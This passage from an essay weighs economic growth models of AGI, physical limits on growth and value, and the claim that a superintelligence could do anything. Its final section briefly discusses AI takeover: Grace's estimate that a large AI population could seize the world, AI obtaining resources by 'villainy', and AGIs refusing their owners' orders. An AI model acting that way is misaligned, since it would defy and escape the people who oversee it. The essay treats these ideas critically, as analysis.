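where L is human work, Q is the computing power assigned to the task and c is the computing power needed to match one person. AGI means that c is finite for every task, though it may be very high for some. Restrepo also assumes that total computing power is finite at every date but grows without limit.

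At first, computers go where they are most useful. As their number grows, it becomes wasteful to pile more of them onto tasks they already do while a fixed number of people holds back the rest, so computers eventually enter every bottleneck task. From then on, if all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A·(Q + H),

where Q is now the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output per unit of computing power. People and computers now add to each other instead of multiplying each other. If Q is already 99 times H, doubling it raises output by 99 percent. In the long run output grows at the same rate as computing power, wages cannot exceed what it costs to replicate a worker with computers, and the share of income going to workers falls towards zero.

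Letting AI do research as well speeds this up. If computing power grows at a rate g, output grows at

g·(1 + 1/β),

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Take 1/β as 0.32, the estimate for the United States that Erdil and Besiroglu use. Computing power that grows by 20 percent a year then produces output growth of about 26 percent a year. That is extremely fast, but it is steady exponential growth, and Restrepo concludes that AGI doesn't lead to a singularity.

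Restrepo's conclusion depends on taking the growth of computing power as given. If people instead spent a fixed share of output on computers, and AI also did the research, the feedback described in the previous section would return and output in the model would reach infinity. So Restrepo shows that AGI does not by itself produce a singularity. Whether one follows in the model depends on how quickly a richer economy can build chips, data centres and power stations, which is also limited by land, energy and construction.

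### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Economists who accept that AI will be extremely capable can still expect moderate growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening and that standard theory allows any growth rate. They still consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. For double-digit growth, they argue, five assumptions must all hold:

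1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things that machines make. Messy jobs, scarce materials and "relational goods", which people buy partly for the human contact, could all draw spending away.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively.

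The second assumption is harder to meet than it sounds. In the table above, the automated tasks' share of spending falls from 95 percent to 16 percent after they have grown 100-fold. The fifth assumption looks less necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for cheap AI workers reaches 30 percent growth without any improvement in technology.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would double the economy in 15 years, though a doubling sounds like a bold prediction. At 16.6 percent a year, the economy would be ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

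Moll has bet on his view. He and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, under terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person in the United States is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. At these odds MacAskill's side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent, so its members can think they will probably lose and still find the bet worth taking. Moll could also win the bet even if the article is wrong, since growth of 12 percent would disprove the article but fall short of the bet's threshold.

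### Anthropic's scenarios

AI companies now employ some of the economists who build these models. Jones went on leave from Stanford to join Anthropic at the end of June 2026, after finishing his paper on weak links, and Korinek works there too. Korinek, Jones and three co-authors (2026) model the American economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They describe modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work.

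According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 in Anthropic's modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Inc. Russia gives the growth rates reached by that year as 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark admitted that the extreme figure, a $44 trillion economy, sounded far-fetched, but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve.

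A bottleneck raises wages for the work that AI cannot do, because that work becomes scarcer relative to everything else. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations falls 11.5 percent below the path without AI, while pay in all other occupations rises 33.6 percent above it. The model leaves out robotics, which is one reason it stops at 2030. But Musk says that growth of 15 percent will come once humanoid robots enter mass production, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI to boost US economy 32% by 2030 but widen wealth gap*.

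### Reasons to expect the bottlenecks to give way

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth and rate how likely each is to prevent it. They think a shortage of land, energy or capital is "unlikely" to do so. They give the same rating to regulation, slow automation, the difficulty of making AI systems behave as intended, and the failure of official statistics to register the growth. They think the difficulty of research is "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth.

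The bottleneck formula covers some of these objections. If AI systems were so unreliable that people had to supervise them, nobody could automate the supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that explosive growth could well fail to occur if a quarter of all tasks stayed with people and the elasticity were about one third. Output would rise eightfold in their version of the formula. They consider both numbers unfavourable but not impossible. Laws that required a human in every courtroom or hospital would have a similar effect. Erdil and Besiroglu counter that smugglers defeated England's past bans on the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, which were meant to protect its industrial lead.

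The disagreement about slow automation is over how long it would take. If full automation multiplied world output by 10,000, output would grow about 12 percent a year if the transition took 80 years and 30 percent a year if it took 35. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most.

Several unlikely objections can add up to a serious doubt. Suppose each of the six had a 15 percent chance of preventing explosive growth. The chance that at least one did so would be 62 percent if they were independent, but 15 percent if either all six prevented it or none did. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that several of them depend on the same unknown, the elasticity of substitution, so simply multiplying the odds would be a mistake.

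Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to listing today's shortages because AGI would redesign production around whatever was scarce. σ is then not fixed, since an inventor who finds a substitute raises it. For example, farmers depended on mined nitrate for fertiliser until chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Byrnes's argument weakens any forecast that holds σ constant for decades. The argument is weaker where building the substitute takes years, and it doesn't apply where the customer wants a particular person. Byrnes grants that growth would not be literally infinite.

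### What forecasters expect, and why they differ

Official and academic forecasts remain close to the historical rate. *AI's phony war?*, from Faster, Please!, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve expect American growth of less than 2 percent a year over the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic, estimates that AI could add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth. People in the AI industry expect far more. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

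| Forecaster | Growth a year | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, Federal Reserve | under 2% | next decade |
| Goldman Sachs | just over 2% | next decade |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | baseline for the next 10–15 years |
| Amodei | 10–15% | what AI could bring about |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | possible within a decade |
| Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him | 100% | the 2030s |

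Output could take longer than a year to double. If it doubled every five years, it would grow about 15 percent a year. Even if it doubled every year for a decade, it would grow 1,024-fold, which is finite.

Most of the disagreement between the two camps is about how much output a given advance in AI would produce, judging by a survey by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues. As Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes it, the researchers asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public about slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. The groups gave broadly similar odds to the three scenarios, but only the AI specialists expected growth to exceed 4 percent a year even if progress was rapid. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) also suggests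 that the two sides start from different beliefs about something other than AI, and notes that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to agree.

The models in this section show which beliefs matter most. People who expect slow growth assume that important tasks will stay with humans for decades, that cheap goods are a poor substitute for what those humans do, and that factories and power stations will take about as long to build as they do now. People who expect explosive growth assume that AI will soon do physical work and research as well as office work, leaving few tasks to slow down the rest and letting machines help build more machines faster. AI's progress at writing software is weak evidence for either side, because software is easy to check and writing it needs no land, materials or time spent with customers.

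## Physical ceilings on output and value

Even if AI removed every economic bottleneck, the economy would still need matter and energy, and physics limits how fast anyone can get more of either. These limits are too distant to affect most forecasts, but they matter for a claim that the payoff is infinite, because that claim covers all of future time.

### Thirty percent growth in one solar system

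People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output after

ln(1.9 × 10^13) / ln(1.3) ≈ 117 years,

where 1.9 × 10^13 is the Sun's output divided by present use. It would pass the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 4.4 × 10^16 watts, after only 29 years. To keep up the pace after year 117, people would need a second Sun in less than three years, and the nearest other star is more than four light-years away. Even perfect engineers could not continue. At 2 percent growth a year, energy use would equal the Sun's output after about 1,500 years.

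Output can grow faster than energy use if each unit of output takes less energy, but computing requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, known as the Landauer limit. A computer can use less by running colder or erasing less, but it has to erase information whenever it corrects an error.

These physical limits don't prevent explosive growth from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that they would block it this century, because the economy is so far below them. They estimate that physics would allow 10^40 arithmetic operations a year on Earth, enough to run 10^17 simulated workers, or about ten million times the world's population. Even if each worker needed as much energy as a person uses now, there would be room for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold expansion.

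Growth of 30 percent a year would use up that room within decades, since a 1,000-fold expansion takes 26 years at that rate and a ten-million-fold expansion takes 61. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires only one such year, which physics clearly permits. But if growth at that rate began soon and continued until 2100, it would require either far more output from each unit of energy or a move into space.

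Capturing the Sun's whole output would take something like a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around it. Some people expect AI to build such things within a few years of taking over AI research. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho (2026) find it quite plausible that AI systems would by then be far better than human experts, but they complain that almost nobody has worked out how hard the construction would be. They suggest defining one technology precisely, fixing the number, speed and tools of the AI workers, and estimating how long the job would take. Nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but if a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could finish the job in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

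Denain and Ho give no estimate of their own for a Dyson sphere, but they mention two related calculations. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double within weeks. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how to take planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output. That would take less than three and a half years at four weeks per doubling, or 117 years at 30 percent annual growth. The gap between these two figures suggests that Denain and Ho's complaint is fair. Nobody has shown that robots could keep doubling so quickly once they needed material from dismantled planets.

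### The galaxy as an upper bound

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) ask in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* how much value humanity could create in the next 100,000 years. If output grew by 2 percent a year for that long, it would be 10^860 times today's level. But nothing travels faster than light, so in that time people could not get beyond the Milky Way and its surroundings, which contain about 3 × 10^42 kilograms of mass, only 6.5 percent of it ordinary matter.

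Sandberg and Manheim ignore that last problem and put deliberately generous values on the whole mass. They compare each total with the present value of everything humanity now produces, as if people invested all of it today, and calculate the average annual return.

| What the galaxy becomes | Total value over 100,000 years | Average annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239, at its 2007 price | $1.5 × 10^49 | 0.075% |
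| Workers who each produce $1 million a year | $4 × 10^51 | 0.08% |
| Workers who each produce today's world output every year | $4 × 10^59 | 0.1% |
| Workers who each produce a googol (10^100) dollars a year | $4 × 10^145 | 0.3% |

The workers weigh 70 kilograms each, need no food or air, and start work across the whole galaxy immediately. If settling the galaxy took 60,000 years, the minimum the speed of light allows, the last return would rise to about 0.5 percent.

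The returns differ so little because an average growth rate depends on the logarithm of the total. Over 100,000 years, making the total ten times larger adds only 0.0023 percentage points to the annual return. So it is harmless that the paper values world output of $100 trillion a year, discounted at 2 percent, at $50 quadrillion instead of $5 quadrillion.

These are averages over a very long period, so they are compatible with a short explosion. At 30 percent a year, output would reach the plutonium total in about three centuries if the matter were close enough to use. In the long run, however, growth has to slow down. Settlers who left the Earth at the speed of light c could reach a volume of

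(4π/3)·(c·t)³

after t years. A quantity that rises with the cube of time grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after a century, 0.3 percent after a thousand years and 0.003 percent after 100,000. Sandberg and Manheim also consider simulated people who take up little room and make things that all the others can enjoy. Even if total value then rose with the square of the population, it would grow at 6/t, only twice as fast. Manheim (2021), in *The Upper Limit of Value*, a summary of the paper, puts the limit on exponential growth over the whole period at "almost certainly well below 1%".

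Growth this slow also keeps present value finite, because a payoff that rises with the cube of time eventually grows more slowly than any constant discount rate above zero. Sandberg and Manheim point out that slow growth is also a reason to use very low discount rates for the distant future, since one common argument for discounting is that money invested now will have grown by then. But even without discounting, the total payoff is finite if people have only finite matter and time.

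### Can value per atom rise for ever?

All of these bounds assume a limit on how much a kilogram of matter can be worth. The economist Bryan Caplan rejected that assumption in a post on Econlib (2009), writing that "Economics is about value, not matter." He asked why growth of 1 percent or even 10 percent couldn't continue forever in simulations if people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones. In a second post on Econlib, he imagined a universe containing one person and one virtual reality machine, where whatever the person thinks happens. He saw no reason to deny that this person's living standard was infinitely greater than ours.

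Robin Hanson answered both posts in *Limits To Growth* on Overcoming Bias. The world economy doubles roughly every 15 years, and at that rate it would grow 10^200-fold in 10,000 years. There are about 10^70 atoms within a million light-years, so each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's living standard, or one person at a standard 10^140 times higher. Hanson thinks supporting that many people per atom is physically impossible.

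Hanson tests the second with a gamble. Someone living at subsistence level can have today's average living standard, about 20 times higher, for certain. Or they can roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the 10^140-fold living standard only if every die shows a 1. If satisfaction rises with the square root of income, the dice are the better choice. Hanson says that no experience is enjoyable enough for people to choose that way. He asks whether Caplan's solitary god would have given up half of an ordinary income for an arbitrarily small chance of becoming a god.

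This result depends on assuming that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. If it rises with the logarithm instead, another common assumption, the person should refuse any odds worse than about 1 in 108. A 10^140-fold income then no longer implies absurd choices, but it brings only 108 times the satisfaction of rising from subsistence to today's average. Hanson has therefore shown that if measured income reached such a height, either most of it would be worth very little to its owner or the owner would be unlike any human, though he accepts that someone might design creatures with such values. He hasn't shown that measured income must stop growing. In a later passage quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he allows that virtual realities could grow in detail without limit, but expects creatures like us to gain far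 less from the extra detail.

Karnofsky (2021), in *This can't go on*, made a similar argument about growth of 2 percent a year. After 8,200 years, there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Some readers replied, as Caplan did, that creativity could raise the quality of life without using more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky first considered one way they could be right. If people valued some new experience at $10^85, which is 10^71 times what the world produces in a year, the economy would be large enough once one person had it. But a person who valued it that highly and was neutral about risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of it. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took the gamble, there would be about a 90 percent chance that all of them died.

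Karnofsky then tries to imagine the best possible use of the galaxy. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth a year of world output, and that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds. With one person per atom living a perfect year, he puts total value at about 3 × 10^78 times today's output. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, so the figure should be 3 × 10^77.) Growth of 2 percent a year would reach either figure in a little over 9,000 years. If it continued for another 1,200 years, everyone's year would have to be worth 20 billion perfect years. Karnofsky admits that this isn't a proof, but he asks why anyone would expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to continue for another 10,000 years. He thinks that beings who understood how to arrange matter for the greatest value would quickly approach the limit instead of improving by 2 percent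 a year.

### The information that matter can hold

Atoms may also be the wrong thing to count. The blog Unenumerated (2009) suggested in reply to Hanson that there might be more "room at the bottom" than a count of atoms allows. Sandberg and Manheim's wider argument avoids this problem, because it concerns how much information a region can hold, whatever carries the information. One version of the limit, the Bekenstein bound, is

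I ≤ 2πRE / ħc,

where I is the information (in units of about 1.4 bits), R is the radius of the region, E is the energy in it, including the energy equivalent of its mass, and ħ is a constant of quantum physics. Storing more information in the same space takes more energy, energy has gravity, and enough of it in one place collapses into a black hole. For the Milky Way, the limit is about 10^106 bits. For a mass and volume like those of a human brain, it is roughly 10^42.

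A system's speed is also limited to 6 × 10^33 distinguishable steps a second for each joule of energy it contains, so finite energy and time allow only finite computation.

Sandberg and Manheim link information to value by treating value as comparative, so one outcome is more valuable than another if someone would choose it over the other. A finite region can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, so the best state is a finite number of steps above the worst. Choices under uncertainty also depend on how much better one outcome is than another. For example, a person who prefers a 1 percent chance of A to the certainty of B must value A at more than 100 times B. But whoever makes the comparison is also physical and can distinguish only finitely many levels of value.

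Some people say that one thing is infinitely better than another, for example that no number of bananas is worth a human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can express this preference in a finite universe. Suppose any amount of good A beats any amount of B, any amount of B beats any amount of C, and nobody can have more than nine of each. Give each A a weight of 100, each B a weight of 10 and each C a weight of 1. A single A then beats nine Bs and nine Cs, 100 to 99. With at most M of each good, the weights are (M + 1)², M + 1 and 1. (The paper gives the largest weight as M² + 1, which is slightly too small.) Even if M were the number of blueberries that the galaxy's mass could make, a good two ranks above blueberries would need a weight of less than a googol.

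This argument rules out an infinite value but sets an extremely high ceiling. A number with 861 digits, enough to record the result of 2 percent growth for 100,000 years, fits into fewer than 3,000 bits. Using a looser limit based on volume, Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the largest number the Milky Way could store would have about 3 × 10^133 digits. Each additional bit doubles the largest number a memory can hold, so value measured this way could grow exponentially while storage expanded. The information limit counters Caplan's claim of an infinite living standard, but doubts about merely enormous living standards still depend on Hanson's and Karnofsky's judgements about what people could enjoy.

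Someone could also object that a brain's ability to rank experiences is different from how good they are. Sandberg and Manheim answer that a difference in value too small to detect by any comparison can't affect a decision. That is convincing if the payoff from AGI is supposed to guide choices. Someone who thinks pleasure has an intensity independent of anyone's ability to compare it will want a separate argument that the intensity is finite.

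### What would have to be false

The ceiling depends on physics that could turn out to be wrong. Faster-than-light travel would be the most direct way around it, but it would also permit time travel, which would make it hard to define when value exists or which action caused it.

Without it, the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. The greatest distance that a signal leaving now can ever cover is

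χ = c·∫ dt / a(t),

summed from now to the end of time, where a(t) is the scale of the universe compared with today. Because the expansion is accelerating, a(t) grows so fast that the sum is finite, and χ is about 14.5 billion light-years. Telescopes can in principle see much further, to 46.5 billion light-years, but nobody can ever reach or affect most of what lies in that range. The sum is finite as long as w, the ratio of pressure to energy density in whatever dominates the expansion, is below −1/3. Sandberg and Manheim cite a measured value of −0.98, give or take 0.06. In 2021 they knew of no evidence for or against the idea that w changes over time. For people to go on reaching new matter for ever, w would have to rise above −1/3 and stay there.

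Matter would also have to last. Current theories predict that protons eventually decay and that black holes evaporate, leaving isolated particles. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could hibernate for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled, and so perform unlimited computation with a finite store of energy. This plan would not work in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, as ours is. The acceleration produces faint radiation that keeps the temperature from falling towards zero, and correcting errors at a fixed temperature eventually uses up any finite store of energy.

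Infinite value in a finite region would require unlimited information storage, which would make perpetual motion possible. A device could sort fast molecules from slow ones forever and extract energy from the difference, because it would never need to use energy to erase its records.

Sandberg and Manheim note that when physicists have revised their theories, the new ones have tended to tighten limits. Relativity added a maximum speed, and quantum mechanics restricted what anyone can measure. Sandberg and Manheim still allow a very small chance that physics permits infinities, which matters more for how people should make decisions than for what they should expect. Endless settlement would require current physics to be wrong about several independent things, including the expansion of the universe and the decay of matter. Even if it were possible, people would have settled only a finite volume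 by any given date, so the payoff could grow without bound but would never be infinite.

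## The argument that a superintelligence could do anything

Physics leaves a great deal of room above present human ability, even if the room is finite. Many people who write about superintelligence expect it to use nearly all of that room. They seldom set out their reasons in one place, but the parts appear in well-known writings. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Someone with the right knowledge can do anything that the laws of physics permit.
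2. A superintelligence would acquire the right knowledge.
3. It would also have the materials, the time and the freedom to use that knowledge.

Therefore a superintelligence could do anything that the laws of physics permit.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It doesn't cover literally "anything", since it excludes perpetual motion and travel faster than light, but such a superintelligence would still remove most of the shortages that hold back growth. The first premise comes from the physicist David Deutsch. The second comes mainly from the statistician I. J. Good and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Writers usually leave the third unstated.

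### What the right knowledge makes possible

*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) states the first premise precisely. A constructor is anything that can change a physical system and remain able to do so again, such as a catalyst, a living cell or a car factory. A task is a change defined by its inputs and outputs, including the energy used and the waste produced. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it and how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so. Otherwise, the task is impossible.

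Deutsch then argues that knowledge is enough to perform any possible task. If an obstacle exists only because people lack knowledge or wealth, it is local, and someone better equipped could overcome it. If it would remain whatever anyone learned, its permanence would itself be a law of nature, and the task would be impossible by definition. These are the only two cases, so no obstacle can permanently block a possible task.

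This can look like a tautology (if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it). *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises that objection and replies that Deutsch's real claim is about barriers. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that nothing except the laws of physics permanently prevents people from creating knowledge. Deutsch (2007), in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, likewise denied that physics contains any "anthropocentric spite" that would halt human improvement at some point. These claims are substantial, since someone who believes that some truths are permanently beyond human reach would reject them. But they don't establish how many resources a solution will require.

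Deutsch deliberately ignores the resources a task would take. He counts a lack of wealth as a local obstacle, so a task can be possible in his sense even if it would take every factory on Earth. He also assumes an unlimited supply of extra memory when he describes what a computer can do, because otherwise no computer would count as universal.

*Travelling at the speed of light* quotes a different wording of his, which says that every transformation "in a given time with given resources" is either against the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Because this wording includes time and resources, curing a disease within ten years on a national health budget is a different task from curing it by Friday with a laptop. The first may be achievable even if physics rules out the second. This version is more useful, but somebody would still have to work out whether each feat is achievable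 with a given deadline and budget.

A solution can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Physics permits a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, and doing so requires knowing only a few numbers, but those numbers are hard to get before the draw. Deutsch could reply that picking winners isn't a possible task, because his definition requires something that succeeds every time. That is a fair reply, but it means nobody can tell whether a task is possible without first knowing whether the necessary knowledge can be obtained. The first premise therefore can't support the second.

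Deutsch himself draws modest conclusions. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he said that unlimited horizons do not guarantee progress, and that decline could begin tomorrow. He also mentioned route-planning problems that nobody could solve within the age of the universe.

### Whether thinking is enough to get the knowledge

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People who repeat that phrase often drop his condition that the machine be docile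 enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's reasoning makes it plausible that machines would become much better at designing machines, but it doesn't establish how quickly or how far they would improve. Yudkowsky, who has written at length about the returns from using intelligence to produce more intelligence, ends *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by calling the subject an open problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the end point as technological maturity, when control over nature is close to the feasible maximum. His definition leaves open how high that maximum is and how long it would take to reach.

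The case for expecting knowledge to achieve a lot begins with what people have already done. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that a single trick for reaching the Moon, curing smallpox and manufacturing computers sounds impossible, yet the human brain is such a trick. This is a good reason not to dismiss a general-purpose ability just because nobody can picture how it would work.

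Eradicating smallpox also required much besides knowledge. Edward Jenner demonstrated vaccination against it in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. People spent some of those 184 years acquiring further knowledge, such as how to make a vaccine that survived tropical heat. But health workers also had to produce the vaccine, carry it to remote villages and win the cooperation of governments. A superintelligence might have supplied the missing knowledge in an afternoon and still needed years for the practical work.

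Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim about how little evidence a powerful mind would need. His story *That Alien Message* imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to change in brightness. The lesson, according to the summary in a rerun of the post, is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. A large team that examined an interstellar transmission bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. The blogger titotal disputes a stronger passage, in which Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

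At 30 frames a second, an apple falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for that fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom and too small for any webcam to detect. The machine could only arrive at general relativity by working through the laws that might govern a universe, and Newton's law is the simpler explanation for this scene. Yudkowsky's claim could still be true, because he says only that the machine would have the theory in mind. But it could think of the theory without knowing that it is correct. If a thousand theories fit the data equally well, a perfect reasoner can rank them by simplicity, but it needs new data to eliminate any of them. Astronomers gathered new data to test Einstein's theory in 1919, when they photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse.

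Deutsch's view of science creates a problem for anyone who uses his first premise to argue that a superintelligence could do anything. The introduction to *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) describes him as a follower of the philosopher Karl Popper, who saw scientific theories as "bold conjectures" that scientists test against evidence but do not derive from it. On that view, a superintelligence could make better guesses and discard the bad ones faster, but it would still have to test them.

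Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine Wired, criticizes "thinkism", the belief that people could solve their problems by thinking alone. He thinks progress also depends on other factors, such as experiments that take time to run. If a new drug took ten years to develop, including six years of trials in patients, instantaneous thinking would still leave the six years of trials.

A defender can answer that a better thinker would need fewer trials, and history gives this some support. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn what the stars were made of. Within 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from the lines in its spectrum. The evidence had always been there in sunlight, as Yudkowsky would expect, but they could interpret it only after heating known substances in a laboratory and recording the light each one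 gave off. Intelligence can therefore reduce the experimentation a discovery requires, sometimes enormously, but that doesn't show it can eliminate the need for experiments.

Deutsch also disagrees that a superintelligence could reach knowledge that people never could. He told Patel that brains are already universal computers, so they differ from other minds only in speed and memory, and people can add both by using machines. If he is right, people could eventually do everything that a superintelligence could, and the payoff from AGI would be getting the same discoveries sooner, much as the commenter on the Manifold poll said. Patel doubted that human speed and memory are so easy to expand. A reply in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* adds that the amount of memory a mind has limits which theories it can understand, since it can't understand a theory too large for its memory.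 The reply also points out that AI systems are finite too.

### Materials, time and freedom

A superintelligence that knew how to build a chip factory would still have to build it. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, acknowledges that material resources could be the main thing holding back a young AI, because the physical world is slow. It then sets this problem aside by assuming that the AI has obtained what it needs "via some unspecified general villainy". That assumption is reasonable in an essay about minds, but it can't support the claim that a superintelligence could do anything, because it is what the third premise was supposed to establish.

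Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether intelligence was ever the main source of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that others built up and shared, and from living among millions of people who coordinate with each other. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They point out that human brains have barely changed since ancient times, while human power has grown immensely through knowledge and tools.

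A mind somewhat better than one person's would therefore probably not match what a whole society does. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of his time, working on it. She also cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ.

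The income figures are weak evidence about superintelligence, since no human genius can make a million copies of himself. Grace accepts that the total amount of machine thinking matters. She expects that AI systems slightly more capable than von Neumann in total could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at working together. Her examples are good evidence that one brilliant machine could not achieve everything alone, but much weaker evidence that a very large population of such machines could not.

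Even a large population would need permission to act, or a way to act without it. Grace points out that what people can do depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them and let them own property. An AI system might have none of these advantages, but it might also gain them by being persuasive or useful. Grace's point therefore makes premise 3 uncertain but doesn't refute it.

An AGI that is free to create knowledge may also be free to refuse its owner's orders. Deutsch thinks a universal constructor, a programmable machine able to perform every possible task, could plausibly exist. It would follow instructions, but someone would have to know what instructions to give it. He guesses that people are not universal constructors, because nobody can program a person who may not want to obey. By his account, AGIs would be capable of the same kinds of thought as people, including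 art, love and evil, so they could presumably refuse too. An owner who wants everything that physics permits needs a machine that both creates knowledge as freely as a person and reliably follows orders, and Deutsch's theory does not show that such a machine is possible.

### From "better than people" to "able to do anything"

Calling a system superintelligent means that its cognitive abilities exceed people's, which doesn't imply that it could do anything. Similarly, a runner who halved the marathon record would be faster than everyone who has ever lived, but still couldn't run a marathon in ten minutes.

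The move from one claim to the other is easy to miss because people drop the word "cognitive" and say that a superintelligence would be better than humans at everything, which then seems to include building reactors and persuading parliaments. They also say, correctly, that nobody can imagine what such a system might think of, and it is easy to go from there to supposing that the system could do whatever they can imagine. But not knowing a system's limits is not evidence that it has none, and is just as compatible with the system turning out to be disappointing.

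In 2025 Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, gave the name "omnipotence fallacy" to the assumption that superior intelligence would bring unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* (Barta, 2023) distinguishes an omnipotent being from an "optipotent" one, which is only as powerful as physics allows. The word "godlike" tends to merge the two ideas. An optipotent being has to accept trade-offs, because improving a physical system in one respect often makes it worse in another.

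Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, explains from experience why the stronger idea is so attractive. He had become convinced that a superintelligent machine would arrive suddenly and hold complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put the probability well below 50 percent, yet he kept returning to that outcome, and other possibilities felt unreal. He traces the attraction partly to science fiction and partly to how highly he valued intelligence, and says the idea appealed to him much as Superman's abilities appeal to audiences. He overcame this by doing research that made him think concretely about other scenarios. He came to think the most likely one was that several world powers would obtain advanced AI at about the same time, with humans still in control.

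Wulfsohn still regards the god scenario as a real possibility. How a belief feels does not affect whether it is true, but his account helps explain why someone might accept the conclusion before examining the premises. The scenario he now expects also conflicts with the third premise, because if several countries have similar systems, each system's freedom to act depends on what the others will tolerate.

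### How far a finite advantage could go

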